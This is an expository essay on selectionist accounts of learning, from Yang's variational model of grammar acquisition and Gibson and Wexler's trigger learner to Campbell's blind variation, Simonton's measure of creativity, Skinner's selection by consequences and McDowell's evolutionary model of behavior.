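According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Language*, Chomsky thought that the sentences children hear can't by themselves explain what they come to know. Charles Yang gives a well-known example in *The Study of Language and Language Acquisition*, the first chapter of the 2002 book *Knowledge and Learning in Natural Language*. "Is Alex singing?" fits the rule that you form a question by moving the first "is" in a statement to the front. But that rule turns "The woman who is singing is happy" into "Is the woman who singing is happy?" Children rarely hear sentences that would correct this mistake, yet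 none of them made it when Crain and Nakayama prompted them to ask such questions. This is evidence that children don't consider every simple rule, but it doesn't show that they choose from a list of complete grammars.

### Jerne's grammar of the immune system

Niels Jerne, who had suggested in a 1967 essay that learning might be selective, returned to the subject in his 1984 Nobel lecture. At the time, immunologists estimated that one animal can make more than ten million different antibodies, about a hundred times the number of words in a language. Jerne therefore compared the binding region of an antibody to a sentence instead of a word. People understand sentences they have never heard, and the immune system responds to molecules that didn't exist until a chemist made them. Jerne thought Chomsky's word "open-ended" described both abilities.

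In this analogy, the inherited DNA segments for antibodies correspond to the deep structure of a language, and mutations in dividing lymphocytes generate further variety. Jerne had more trouble finding a counterpart to meaning, but suggested the distinction between the body's own molecules and foreign ones.

The analogy doesn't fit language learning very well. In the analogy, antibodies are the sentences, and an antigen selects among them. A child would instead have to select a grammar, using other people's sentences as evidence, and Jerne did not propose that children do this. He ends the lecture with Chomsky's hypothesis that some universal features of language are innate, and adds that linguistics would become a branch of biology if the hypothesis were verified.

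### Does selection replace learning?

In 1989 the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini went further and argued that there is no such thing as learning in the traditional sense. The argument has four steps:

1. Learning in the traditional sense is instruction, in which the environment gives the organism a structure it did not have.
2. Biologists once explained both evolution and antibodies by instruction, and in both cases they turned to selection instead.
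3. Generative grammar, the kind of linguistics that Chomsky founded, suggests the same for language, because children only fix the values of parameters they already have.
4. So what people call learning is really selection among innate options, and psychologists who still defend learning are repeating the biologists' old mistakes.

The second step has the same weakness as Jerne's list of cases, since successes chosen in hindsight are weak evidence about the next case. The third step depends on whether parameters exist. Even if both steps are right, they show only that children don't acquire grammar by instruction. Selecting among options that already exist can still be learning, as when someone tries every key on a ring and learns which one opens the door.

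The amount of information also counts against the conclusion. Gibson and Wexler (1994) calculate in *Triggers* that 40 two-valued parameters would allow 2^40, or about 10^12, grammars. Picking out one of them takes up to 40 bits of information. A baby can grow up speaking either English or Japanese, so the information that distinguishes the two has to come from what the baby hears.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a related argument about concepts. In Fodor's view, learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about what it applies to and testing the hypothesis against experience. But a person must already have the concept of blue to consider the hypothesis that "blue" applies to blue things. Fodor concluded that people can learn only concepts built out of simpler ones, and that experience merely triggers the rest.

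Color is a favorable case for Fodor's argument. *Learning and Selection* (2008) points out that infants can tell colors apart at four months, before anyone could reward them for doing so. They still have to learn which word goes with which color. The argument is much less convincing for a concept such as "proton". It also assumes that the only way to acquire a concept is to test hypotheses about it.

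Triggering can also occur without learning. Gibson and Wexler mention an implausible learner that hears a first sentence of n words and adopts grammar number n. This learner selects from a prepared list, but its choice doesn't depend on whether the grammar fits the sentence. If the choice does depend on fit, selecting among options is a way of learning, and Piattelli-Palmarini's conclusion doesn't follow.

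### Gibson and Wexler's learner

Gibson and Wexler describe a learner that has one grammar at a time and does the following with each sentence it hears:

1. It tries to analyze the sentence with its current grammar. If this works, it changes nothing.
2. If the analysis fails, it picks one parameter at random and switches its value.
3. It tries the sentence again. It keeps the new value if the sentence now fits, and otherwise restores the old one.

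The learner needs no memory of earlier sentences and no correction from adults. Suppose it is learning English but starts with the order object, verb, subject. "Mary sleeps" doesn't fit because the subject comes first, so the learner switches the parameter for the subject's position, which gives subject, object, verb. "Mary eats apples" doesn't fit that order, so the learner switches the order of verb and object, which gives the English order of subject, verb, object.

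In his book, Yang calls such models "transformational", because a single grammar changes into another. But the change is random, and the sentence determines only whether the learner keeps it. The learner is therefore selecting between two variants, like the person who files copies of a key at random and keeps whichever works better.

The learner can get stuck when parameters interact. German and Dutch have a verb-second rule, which puts the verb second in a main clause whatever comes first, as in "Yesterday bought Hans the book". Suppose a learner exposed to English has arrived at a grammar with this rule and the underlying order verb, object, subject. The learner can analyze "Hans bought the book", where the verb is second, but not "Yesterday Hans bought the book". Switching any one parameter gives a grammar that still puts the verb right after "yesterday". The learner would have to change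 two parameters at once, which it can't do, so it never reaches English.

With three parameters, there are eight grammars and 56 pairs of a starting grammar and a different target. Gibson and Wexler searched these pairs by computer and found six in which the learner can never reach the target. In other pairs, the learner may reach the target or get stuck on the way, and no starting grammar guaranteed success for every target. They thought the most promising solution was for children to leave some parameters alone at first. In all six pairs, the starting grammar has the verb-second rule and the target lacks it, so a child who considered that rule last could avoid getting stuck.

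In *Learning from Triggers*, Berwick and Niyogi modeled the learner as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the current one. They found further problem states and doubted that children learn this way. Yang's book also cites Kohl's search of a space with 12 parameters, which allows 4,096 grammars. Many of those grammars were unlearnable even from the best starting point.

### Yang's variational learner

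Yang (1999), in *A Selectionist Theory of Language Acquisition*, proposed that children keep all the possible grammars, each with a probability. For every sentence, the child picks a grammar i according to these probabilities and tries to analyze the sentence with it. If it succeeds, the probabilities change as follows:

new p_i = p_i + η × (1 − p_i)

new p_j = (1 − η) × p_j, for every other grammar j

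If it fails, they change in the other direction:

new p_i = (1 − η) × p_i

new p_j = (1 − η) × p_j + η / (N − 1), for every other grammar j

N is the number of grammars and η is again the learning rate. With two equally likely grammars and a learning rate of 0.1, a success raises the chosen grammar's probability from 0.5 to 0.55, and a failure lowers it to 0.45. Some methods for training language models similarly raise the probability of successful outputs.

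Suppose the first grammar fails on 10 percent of sentences and the second on 30 percent. Call the first grammar's probability p. It rises if the child picks the first grammar and succeeds, or picks the second and fails. The chance of a rise is therefore:

U = 0.9 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p)

A rise adds η × (1 − p) and a fall subtracts η × p, so the average change is η × (U − p). This equals η × (0.3 × (1 − p) − 0.1 × p). At p = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the average change is 0.01. It reaches zero at:

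p = 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75

The probability fluctuates from sentence to sentence, but its expected value settles at 0.75. If the first grammar never failed, the limit would be 1.

Yang's rule has no traps, because each failure gives some probability to all the other grammars. This also makes it differ from the replicator equation. Under that equation, a grammar that succeeds 90 percent of the time would keep gaining on one that succeeds 70 percent until it had taken over. Under Yang's rule, the worse grammar keeps a quarter of the probability, because it gains whenever the better one fails.

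Yang's 1999 paper blurs this difference. For a target grammar that never fails, it gives the expected growth in probability as the competitor's failure rate times the probabilities of both grammars. That would produce an S-shaped curve, and Yang cites evidence of such curves in children's development. But under the stated rule, growth is proportional to the competitor's probability alone, as the 2002 book correctly has it. Learning is therefore fastest at the start, and S-shaped development is no evidence for the rule. A rule that only rewarded successes would produce an S-curve. Yang also says in the book that he is committed to gradual selection among coexisting grammars, not to this particular rule.

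The rule comes from the psychology of learning, where Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller developed it in the 1950s to describe how rewards change the probability of simple responses. Yang replaced the responses with grammars. His theory is selectionist in Price's sense, since the proportions of the grammars change while the grammars stay the same. The grammars are not units of evolution, because they do not multiply or produce new ones.

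A child couldn't keep track of 10^12 separate probabilities, but could keep one for each of 40 parameters. But if the child then fails to analyze a sentence, the failure doesn't show which parameter is wrong. Budnick later generalized Yang's learner and showed that learning is still possible in rich, realistic settings when each sentence provides only one bit of feedback.

### Evidence from children's errors

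If children had one grammar at a time, their speech should fit some adult language and then change abruptly when they switched. Yang argues that neither happens. Young English speakers often leave out subjects, as in "help Daddy" for "I help Daddy", but less often than Italian or Chinese children of the same age. They also leave out objects much less often than Chinese children do. Adam and Eve, two American children whom Roger Brown studied, showed no sudden change in how often they used subjects. Dutch children's use of the verb-second rule also increases gradually.

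Yang explains why English-speaking children drop subjects by a mixture of grammars, in which one that allows missing subjects gradually loses probability. When these children drop subjects in questions, the questions almost always use words like "where" and "how", and hardly ever "who" or "what". Yang argues that existing explanations based on imperfect knowledge or performance don't predict this pattern.

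The model also predicts that children learn a feature sooner if the competing grammars fail more often. Yang estimated the frequency of the decisive sentences from recordings of adults talking to children:

| Feature | Decisive sentences | Approximate age of mastery |
|---|---|---|
| French verbs come before "not" and adverbs | 7–8% | 20 months |
| Verb-second rule | 1.3% (Dutch) | 36–39 months (German) |
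| English sentences need a subject | 1% | 36 months |

More than 90 percent of the English sentences had a subject, but a grammar with optional subjects can analyze most of these too. The decisive sentences are those it cannot analyze, such as "There is a man in the room", where "there" refers to nothing and is present only because English requires a subject. A learner that followed only the frequency of surface patterns should master English subjects before French verb placement, but children do the opposite.

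This is a success for the model, though it rests on only three cases, and one of them combines sentence counts from Dutch with ages from German. The model is also very sensitive to noise in the English case. Adults sometimes drop subjects, as in "Seems good to me". If such sentences made the English grammar fail 1 percent of the time, as often as its competitor, its probability would settle at 0.5, and adults would drop subjects far more often than they do. Even a failure rate of 0.1 percent would leave the competitor with a probability of about 0.09.

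Dey and Sakas (2025), in *Performance and competence intertwined*, suggest that children's own mistakes add to this noise. They build on Orfitelli and Hyams's observation that young English speakers often mistake commands, which usually have no subject, for statements. Dey and Sakas added a measure of this confusion to a modified version of Yang's learner, and their simulations supported the idea that the confusion promotes a temporary grammar without obligatory subjects. If they are right, the rarity of the decisive sentences is only part of the reason children master English subjects late, so the delay is weaker evidence for Yang's prediction about rates.

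### Do children need a list of grammars?

Linguists have never agreed on a list of parameters, and some who work in Chomsky's tradition now think the parameter model is wrong. Gibson and Wexler faced a version of this problem in 1994, when Richard Kayne proposed a theory that would eliminate their word-order parameters. They replied that languages would still differ in word order, so linguists would have to explain the differences otherwise, and the learning problem might be just as hard. Yang similarly says in his book that the variational learner requires only a finite, non-arbitrary set of possible grammars, whichever theory supplies it. This defends the learning rule but doesn't show that children have such a set. The model's predictions also depend on which grammars are in the set.

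Usage-based linguists, such as Michael Tomasello, reject the list. They think children begin with particular phrases, like "I want" followed by the name of a thing, and gradually generalize from them. This accounts for gradual development without competing grammars, but it must still explain the order in which children master French verb placement and English subjects. Yang (2018), in *A Formalist Perspective on Language Acquisition*, argues for getting past this dispute with precise mathematical models of what children start with and how experience changes it.

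Language models can be used to test whether learning a grammar requires a list of options. They start with random weights and no parameters in Chomsky's sense, yet current models write grammatical text in many languages. In 2002, Yang could still object that no neural network had passed the "wug test", which asks for forms of invented words, such as the past tense of a made-up verb. Current models do this easily, and they also correctly form questions such as "Is the woman who is singing happy?" Learning a grammar therefore does not require a prepared list of grammars. It may still require some bias toward certain patterns, since a network's design and training method make some patterns easier to learn than others.

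This doesn't show that children learn without a list. Large language models train on trillions of words, whereas a child hears perhaps tens of millions before starting school. Children also hear speech in situations that help them understand it. Yang's comparison of French and English suggests that a more informative test would be to train models on the amount and kind of speech that children hear and record the order in which they master features. A model that used subjects correctly from early on, because more than 90 percent of its English sentences had them, would end up with the same grammar as a child but would have learned it differently.

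## Blind variation and selective retention

A child in Yang's theory has every possible grammar from the start, but someone inventing a tool or a scientific theory has to come up with the options. In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that these options come from blind variation, which means producing variants without knowing which will succeed. He thought every real gain in knowledge depended on it, from the adaptations of the simplest organisms to modern physics.

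Campbell's last paper, published in *Evolution and Cognition* (1997) a year after his death, reprints the core of his 1960 argument. Blind variation and selective retention requires a way to introduce variation, a consistent way to select among the variants, and a way to preserve and reproduce the selected ones. Campbell argues that the variation must be blind because an attempt already known to work uses existing knowledge and adds nothing to it. New knowledge goes beyond what anyone could foresee, so the attempts that succeed must start out as blind as those that fail.

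Others had similar ideas before Campbell. In 1855, four years before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain wrote that discovery depends so heavily on chance that the best hope is to make many experiments. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, recounts that Darwin bought Bain's book on a friend's advice and never read it. William James gave an openly Darwinian account of new ideas in 1880, and in the early 1950s J. W. S. Pringle and W. Ross Ashby compared natural selection with trial-and-error learning. Campbell's main addition was an account of how blind trials could lead to behavior that does not look blind at all.

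### What "blind" means

Blind variation need not be random. In *Universal Selection Theory*, Cziko describes a thief who has stolen a bank card and doesn't know its four-digit code. The thief can try every code in order from 0000 to 9999. This search is systematic, but it is blind because the order has nothing to do with which code is right.

The variants need not be equally likely either. A thief who prefers numbers whose keys are close together is still searching blindly, unless card owners have the same preference. A thief who tries birthdays first is not completely blind, because many people use birthdays as codes. Stein and Lipton (1989), in *Where Guesses Come From*, say that the chance of a genetic mutation is likewise not correlated with the good or harm it would do. Campbell later tried replacing "blind" with "unjustified", because nobody has good reason to expect a particular variant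 to succeed. The new word never caught on.

A blind search can still build on earlier results. Suppose the bank machine revealed after each digit whether it was correct. The thief would then need at most 40 guesses, ten for each digit, instead of up to 10,000. The thief would still guess each digit blindly, but could keep the digits already found.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The trial-and-error method* objects that the success of evolutionary theory shows that blindness is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. The objection is right that selection can eliminate bad variants whether or not foreknowledge guided their production. But Campbell's claim was about new knowledge, and any foreknowledge that guides a trial is knowledge we already had.

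### Shortcuts that stand in for trial and error

Animals and people usually do much better than the thief. Campbell explained this by a hierarchy of shortcuts, which he called vicarious processes because they stand in for slower or more dangerous trials. Pain is a simple example. Natural selection can remove a harmful behavior by killing the animals that engage in it. Once animals have evolved to feel pain from harmful things, an individual can survive by dropping the behavior when it hurts.

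Campbell's examples include several ways in which a person can find out where things are:

1. Someone who can't see and has no cane finds a table by bumping into it.
2. With a cane, the person sweeps the space ahead, and the cane hits the table first. Each sweep is still a blind trial, since the person doesn't know beforehand what it will meet.
3. Some blind people also use echoes. Sound spreads through the room, and the table reflects some of it.
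4. Someone who can see the table gets much the same knowledge from reflected light, without touching anything.

Thought can replace movement as well. *Evolution Within the Body*, also by Cziko, describes a test in which an animal sees food behind a fence and must first move away from the food to get around the fence. Chickens rush about until they happen to reach a spot where they can see the way around. Chimpanzees can look first and then walk around the fence. In Campbell's view, the chimpanzee also tries out routes, but mentally.

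The hierarchy is nested because selection at one level produces the shortcuts used at the next. Natural selection produced eyes, for example, and what people have seen helps them decide which routes to consider. Campbell also made the stronger claim that every shortcut itself contains blind variation and selective retention. This is easy to accept for the cane but harder for sight, which seems to locate the table without trials.

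Campbell argued that seeing is a kind of guessing. In the *Evolution and Cognition* paper, he discusses an advertisement with a silhouette that looks like a gunman but turns out to be the shadow of a woman playing tennis. The viewer's culture and experience supply the possible interpretations, and the shape triggers one of them. This shows that viewers bring a repertoire to what they see, but not that they produce interpretations blindly and then reject the bad ones, because the shape might lead them straight to one interpretation. Bickhard and Campbell (2003) acknowledge in *Variations in Variation and Selection* that there is less agreement about selectionist models of vision than about those of trial-and-error learning.

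A shortcut can also mislead, because it responds to a sign of success instead of success itself. An artificial sweetener, for example, tastes good but provides little or no energy. *The Organization of Knowledge* raises the more basic problem that Campbell never explained what makes one process stand in for another. It argues that this depends on how the process regulates an organism's behavior and internal state, and that a theory of selection alone can't explain it.

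Campbell warned that selection doesn't guarantee truth. He noticed that the pattern of variation, selection and reproduction described the Appalachian churches his relatives attended just as well as it described science. The beliefs that survive are those that fit whatever selected them, which may be the need to hold a group together.

### Popper and Dennett

The philosopher Karl Popper held a similar view, and wrote that "from the amoeba to Einstein, the growth of knowledge is always the same". In Popper's account, both organisms and scientists put forward tentative solutions and eliminate the ones that fail. Scientists therefore use observations to try to refute their conjectures, not to derive theories.

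Daniel Dennett gave a different reason for expecting selection in the mind. His 1975 essay "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away" takes its title from the psychologist Edward Thorndike's principle that animals repeat successful behaviors. Dennett thought that behaviorists were wrong to apply this principle only to outward behavior, and that something like it must also happen inside the head.

The argument is that an explanation of intelligence is circular unless it ends in processes that require no intelligence. If a psychologist says that people solve a problem because some part of the mind recognizes the best solution, the intelligence of that part still has to be explained. Generating and testing candidates can avoid this circularity, since the generator can work without information about which candidates are good, and the test may be very simple. If either requires intelligence, that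 intelligence needs the same kind of explanation.

Dennett later used this idea to distinguish four kinds of creature, which Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, summarizes:

- Darwinian creatures adapt only over generations, by natural selection.
- Skinnerian creatures also learn by trying out behaviors.
- Popperian creatures can test behaviors mentally and discard the bad ones before acting.
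- Gregorian creatures use language and other social tools to benefit from what others have discovered.

Dennett argues convincingly that intelligence must come from unintelligent parts, but he doesn't establish that generating and testing is the only way this can happen. Godfrey-Smith's counterexample is classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another. Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell came before food without having to try out different behaviors. Even the roundworm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, can learn this way. Some specialists doubt that experiments can cleanly separate classical conditioning from trial-and-error learning, so the example isn't decisive. But if the usual description of conditioning is right, animals can learn something useful without selecting among trials.

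### The objection that human guesses are guided

Most critics of Campbell start from the fact that people don't guess blindly. Stein and Lipton argue that it would be a miracle if an astronomer who guessed at random usually came up with hypotheses about asteroids rather than unrelated subjects. A chemist puzzled by one compound instead considers explanations that worked for similar compounds.

Stein and Lipton first reply that failed guesses are often hidden. They borrow an example from Dennett, in which a con artist tells half of a group of gamblers that one team will win and tells the other half the opposite. The next week the con artist writes only to those who received the correct prediction, and divides them in half again. After five rounds, 32 of the original 1,024 gamblers have seen only correct predictions, and may conclude that the sender knows the future. A scientist may similarly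 forget the ideas that failed, or never have been conscious of them.

Stein and Lipton accept that blind variation alone can't explain scientific discovery, because nobody could plausibly produce something as complex as Kepler's laws in one random guess. Biologists face the same problem with wings. Part of their answer is that a half-wing may have been useful for something else, such as trapping insects, before it was useful for flight. Stein and Lipton think that heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide guesses, play a similar role. Heuristics restrict which hypotheses a scientist considers, but most of them arose largely by blind variation, and people kept them because they worked. Some others may be innate.

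Bickhard and Campbell turn this into a general argument. When something fits its environment, the fit came from luck, selection or prior guidance. But the guidance must itself have come from luck or earlier selection. Since luck can't explain regular success, selection must have played a part at some point.

Campbell's theory risks being unfalsifiable. A guess that looks blind supports it, and when a guess looks guided, a defender can say that an earlier round of blind guessing produced the guidance. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Principle of Blind Variation* explicitly postulates that every case of non-blindness has such an explanation. Cziko replies that the theory is not true by definition, since we can imagine people gaining knowledge by prayer or, as many philosophers have thought they do, by passively absorbing associations from experience.

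That reply shows that the theory could be false, but it doesn't give a practical way to find out whether it is. The argument about prior guidance also supports only the claim that selection occurred somewhere in the history of every ability to learn, not the claim that each act of learning is itself selection. For example, locksmiths may have discovered impressioning by trial and error, but a locksmith who files at the marks isn't guessing. Cziko makes a similar distinction and concludes that Campbell goes too far if he means that every process that produces fit must itself now work by selection.

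### Simonton's degrees of blindness

The psychologist Dean Simonton, Campbell's most active defender, replies to the critics that blindness is a matter of degree. Simonton describes each idea by three numbers between 0 and 1:

- p is the initial probability that the person produces the idea.
- u is how useful the idea turns out to be.
- v is how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand.

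An idea's blindness is 1 − v. When James Watson was working out how the four bases of DNA pair up, he had four arrangements to try and knew that one of them had to work. Simonton puts v at about 0.25 for each, so each trial was about three-quarters blind. Simonton also defines two other quantities:

sightedness = p × u × v

creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

| Case | p | u | v | Blindness | Sightedness | Creativity |
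|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a formula known to work | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lucky first guess | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful hunch | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Completely unexpected discovery | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The useful hunch is equally sighted and creative, so showing that an idea was partly guided doesn't refute Simonton's version of the theory. It would refute a version in which ideas are either blind or not, which is how the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner understands "blind."

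But the formula for creativity already contains the factor 1 − v, so a fully sighted idea scores zero however original and useful it is. The conclusion that creativity requires blindness follows from the definition. Simonton acknowledges that this can look like a tautology, and relies on predictions to give the theory empirical content. If people can't tell in advance which ideas will work, they should produce many useless ones, their ideas shouldn't steadily improve from one to the next, and they should sometimes return to an idea they had put aside. If highly creative people usually got their best ideas on the first try, the theory would fail as a general account of exceptional creativity.

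Picasso's sketches for the painting *Guernica* fit these predictions, since they include many unused variants and returns to earlier ideas. Simonton grants that single cases can't confirm the theory. Experiments with randomness are also inconclusive. In one that Cziko cites, people invented the best objects when the experimenters chose both the parts and the purpose at random. In a more recent one, exposure to randomness had no effect on creativity. Simonton dismisses the second result because blind variation needn't be random, but for the same reason the first result gives the theory little support.

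Gabora (2013) objects to the *Guernica* example on other grounds. Each sketch changes the standards by which the artist judges the next, so the sketches aren't a set of variants competing under one standard. The changing standards are a more serious problem than the lack of simultaneous variants. Selection can work on one variant at a time, as it does in Gibson and Wexler's model of the language learner, but Campbell himself required selection to be consistent.

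Simonton's measure is also limited because v describes what a person knows about an idea, not how the idea came about. A chess master may be unsure whether the first move that comes to mind is good, even though years of practice have made such moves much better than chance. The move would count as fairly blind by Simonton's measure, but not by the definition Stein and Lipton use for mutations, under which a variant is blind if producing it is not correlated with its success. Unlike Simonton's measure, their definition can apply to a process in which nobody knows anything.

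In such a process, a change is blind if information about success enters only after the variant is produced, and guided if it enters before. A person who files keys at random gets that information after each cut, while a locksmith who uses impressioning gets it before. Both build on earlier rounds, so starting from the best result so far doesn't make a change guided. One could test for guidance by collecting many changes made from the same starting point, before anyone has rejected any, and checking whether they help more often than arbitrary changes of the same size. Simonton excludes calculations that repeatedly correct their own error from blind variation because they use information about success before making each change. A gradient likewise supplies a direction of improvement before the weights change.

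## Operant learning as selection by consequences

An animal that learns by trial and error finds out whether an action works only after performing it. In the 1890s Edward Thorndike studied this by shutting hungry cats in boxes with food outside. A cat scratched and pushed at everything until it happened to trigger the release, for example by pulling a loop. Over many trials, the cat stopped making the useless movements and escaped sooner. According to Thorndike's law of effect, an action becomes more likely in the same situation if it leads to satisfaction and less likely if it leads to discomfort.

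The American psychologist B. F. Skinner restated the law of effect without reference to feelings. He defined a reinforcer as any consequence that makes the behavior it follows more frequent, and an operant as a class of actions with a common effect. A rat may press a lever with either paw, but both movements belong to the same operant because both work the lever.

The law of effect explains how an existing action becomes more frequent, but animals can also learn to do things they have never done. Skinner taught animals new behaviors by shaping, which means reinforcing successive approximations to the final behavior. Suppose a pigeon often turns by 10 to 30 degrees, and a trainer wants it to turn a full circle. The trainer first gives it food only for the largest of these turns. Turns of about 30 degrees become common, and because no two are exactly alike, some reach 40 or 50 degrees. The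 trainer then gives food only for those, and keeps raising the standard.

A single round of selection would only change how often the pigeon made its usual turns. Repeated rounds, with new variation around each success, extend its behavior far beyond the original range, as hypermutation does for antibodies.

### Skinner's three kinds of selection

By 1953 Skinner was already comparing reinforcement with natural selection, writing that "novel forms of behavior are selected or discarded through reinforcement". The psychologist David Palmer quotes this in a foreword to Skinner's *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (1969). The full thesis came in a 1981 essay in *Science*. In *Selection by consequences*, which Skinner republished in 1984, human behavior is the joint product of three processes:

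- Natural selection acts through survival and reproduction, and gives a species its inborn behavior.
- Operant conditioning, which is learning from reinforcement, selects behavior within one lifetime.
- Cultural evolution selects the practices of groups. Skinner held that a practice evolves because of its effect on the group, and not because it reinforces individual members.

Natural selection produced the capacity for operant conditioning. Inborn behavior works well only in conditions like those in which it evolved, so an animal that can learn has an advantage when conditions change. Skinner called selection by consequences a causal mode "found only in living things, or in machines made by living things". The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *A brief survey of operant behavior* (2014) says that neither natural selection nor operant conditioning seems to leave any place for a prior plan.

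Skinner conceded that the parallel is loose in one respect, because parents transmit genes to their offspring, while reinforced behavior is transmitted only in the sense that it remains in the individual's repertoire. Operants do not multiply in this description, so they are not units of evolution as Maynard Smith defined them. They can still undergo selection in Price's sense, because some kinds of behavior become more common than others in a way related to their effects.

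Skinner's claim that selection is a separate causal mode, which replaces the kind of explanation classical mechanics offers, is harder to defend. Burgos (2018), in *Selection by consequences, causality and essentialism*, objects that no defender has clarified what either causal mode is. The philosopher Elliott Sober has described natural selection as a force that pushes gene frequencies in a direction, much as Newtonian forces push particles. If that description works, selection is compatible with mechanics. Skinner's comparison between natural selection and learning doesn't depend on a separate causal mode, since the two could resemble each other even if both worked by ordinary causes.

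### Where new behavior comes from

A theory of selection also has to explain where the variants come from. In 1971 John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag separated the principles that produce variation in behavior from those that select among the results. Their evidence came from repeating an experiment in which Skinner gave pigeons food at regular intervals whatever they did. Skinner had reported in 1948 that most of the birds developed odd rituals, such as turning in circles. He proposed that food had happened to arrive after some movement and had reinforced it.

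Staddon and Simmelhag watched their pigeons more closely and found that most of them ended up pecking shortly before the food was due. Early in training, the birds more often had their heads in the feeder when food arrived. Accidental reinforcement should have strengthened that behavior, but pecking replaced it. The regular food itself seems to have triggered pecking, which is how pigeons normally eat.

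So the variation was not entirely blind, because evolution had given the birds a tendency to produce behavior that usually works with food before any consequence in the experiment could select it. William Baum, a behavior analyst, goes further in *Rethinking Reinforcement* (2012) and calls the concept of reinforcement "at least incomplete and almost certainly incorrect". He prefers to describe how animals divide their time among activities, and how events such as the arrival of food induce some activities rather than others.

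Skinner's account also didn't explain what happens inside the animal. In 1993 John Donahoe, José Burgos and David Palmer proposed a neural network in which some units respond to stimuli and others produce behavior. A reinforcer sends a signal throughout the network, strengthening connections between units that have just been active together. After many trials, a few pathways from stimulus to response dominate, a process Donahoe and colleagues described as the selection of pathways.

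Burgos worked for about a decade on extending this idea to Pavlovian conditioning, then concluded that the model did not need the selectionist framework and dropped it, but kept the network. The network's equations and predictions are the same with or without the selectionist description, so its successes support the proposed mechanism but don't show that selection is the right name for it.

### Behavior as a population

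The units of selection are also unclear. A lever press is over in a moment, so it can't survive, and it leaves no offspring. This was a problem for David Hull, Rodney Langman and Sigrid Glenn, who wanted a definition of selection wide enough to include operants.

The case for treating operant learning as selection is strongest when the variants are kinds of behavior rather than single acts. In *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process*, Baum argues that evolution requires variation, selection and recurrence, and that copying is only one way for something to recur. For example, a pigeon that pecks a key today will probably peck it tomorrow. Baum thinks psychologists can study this recurrence without knowing how the nervous system produces it. Darwin, similarly, could see that parents' traits tend to reappear in their offspring even though he knew nothing of modern genetics.

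On this view, the effects of behavior define its units. An ape might catch termites with its fingers, a leaf, a stick or a leaf stem. These four methods do the same job, and they compete because the ape's time is limited. If sticks bring in more termites, the ape will use them more and the other methods less.

This answers the objection that acts do not persist, and it identifies shares that can rise and fall, but it is less successful in finding a counterpart to descent. A mouse has two particular parents, but a key peck has no particular earlier peck as its parent. The same bird produced the earlier and later pecks, and food changed the bird in between. We can call the later pecks descendants of the earlier ones, but neither the facts nor the Price equation requires us to.

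### McDowell's evolving behaviors

The psychologist Jack McDowell supplied the missing ancestry in a computer model first published in 2004. It assumes that an organism contains an unseen population of potential behaviors that reproduce. Riley (2022), in *Approximating McDowell's Evolutionary Theory of Behavior Dynamics with Stochastic Neural Networks*, gives the usual version:

1. The program creates 100 behaviors, each a random whole number from 0 to 1,023. Numbers close together stand for similar behaviors, and the scale is circular, so 1,023 is next to 0. The program also writes each number as ten binary digits, which serve as the behavior's genes.
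2. At each moment the simulated organism performs one behavior, which it draws at random from the 100. In a typical experiment with two levers, numbers from 471 to 511 work one lever and numbers from 512 to 552 work the other. All other numbers stand for activities such as grooming or sleeping.
3. If the behavior earns a reinforcer, the program chooses 100 pairs of parents and favors behaviors close to the one that succeeded. Otherwise it chooses the parents at random.
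4. Each pair has one child, which takes each of its ten digits from either parent with equal probability.
5. Mutation flips one random digit in about 10 percent of the children.
6. The children replace the old population, and the program returns to step 2.

According to Emory University, where McDowell developed the model, it has no other features. The strength of selection in step 3 depends on how quickly a behavior's chances fall with its distance, x, from the successful one. In the common version, the program draws the distances of parents from this distribution:

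p(x) = 2 / (3μ) − 2x / (9μ²), for x between 0 and 3μ

The average distance, μ, is usually 40, so behaviors more than 120 away can't become parents. If behavior 491 has just earned food, the program is 3.4 times as likely to draw the distance to behavior 512 (21) as the distance to behavior 400 (91). A smaller μ makes the program tend to choose parents closer to the rewarded behavior, which is how McDowell represents a larger reward.

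These behaviors meet Maynard Smith's conditions because they multiply, vary and have heredity. But the process assigns fitness differently from natural selection. Only one of the 100 behaviors interacts with the environment at each moment, and the others become parents because they resemble it. In natural selection, a moth does not gain offspring when a similar moth escapes a bird.

The version in Kulubekova (2012), *Computational Model of Selection by Consequences*, departs further from natural selection. It measures distance from the middle of the range of behaviors that work the lever, instead of from the behavior that earned food. If behavior 475 earns food, measuring from 475 makes 465 a better parent than 495, although 465 doesn't work the lever. Measured from the middle of the range, 491, behavior 495 is much better. An animal can't learn where the middle of the range is from a pellet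 of food, so this version gives the population some guidance that a reinforcer alone would not supply.

### The fit to the matching law

McDowell's model makes predictions that can fail. In 1961 Richard Herrnstein gave pigeons two keys that paid off at different rates, and found that the birds divided their pecks in about the same ratio as the food they received. Later work led to a more general equation:

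B₁ / B₂ = b × (R₁ / R₂)^a

B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of responses to the two options, and R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of reinforcers from them. b measures any bias toward one option, and a measures sensitivity to the difference in reinforcement. With b = 1 and a = 1, an option reinforced four times as often gets four times as many responses. In animals, a is usually about 0.8, so that option gets only about three times as many. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* reports that the equation typically accounts for at least 90 percent of the variation in animals' choices.

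No rule in McDowell's model mentions matching, yet the model's behavior follows the equation. Riley reports these results for mutation rates between 7.5 and 14 percent:

| Sensitivity to | Live animals | Model, mean | Model, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often each option pays | about 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.78–0.85 |
| How large each payment is | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.64–0.71 |

The animal figure for size is an average over studies with only 34 subjects in total, whose individual results ranged from 0.26 to 0.87. The model's figure is well within that range, but many other values would be too.

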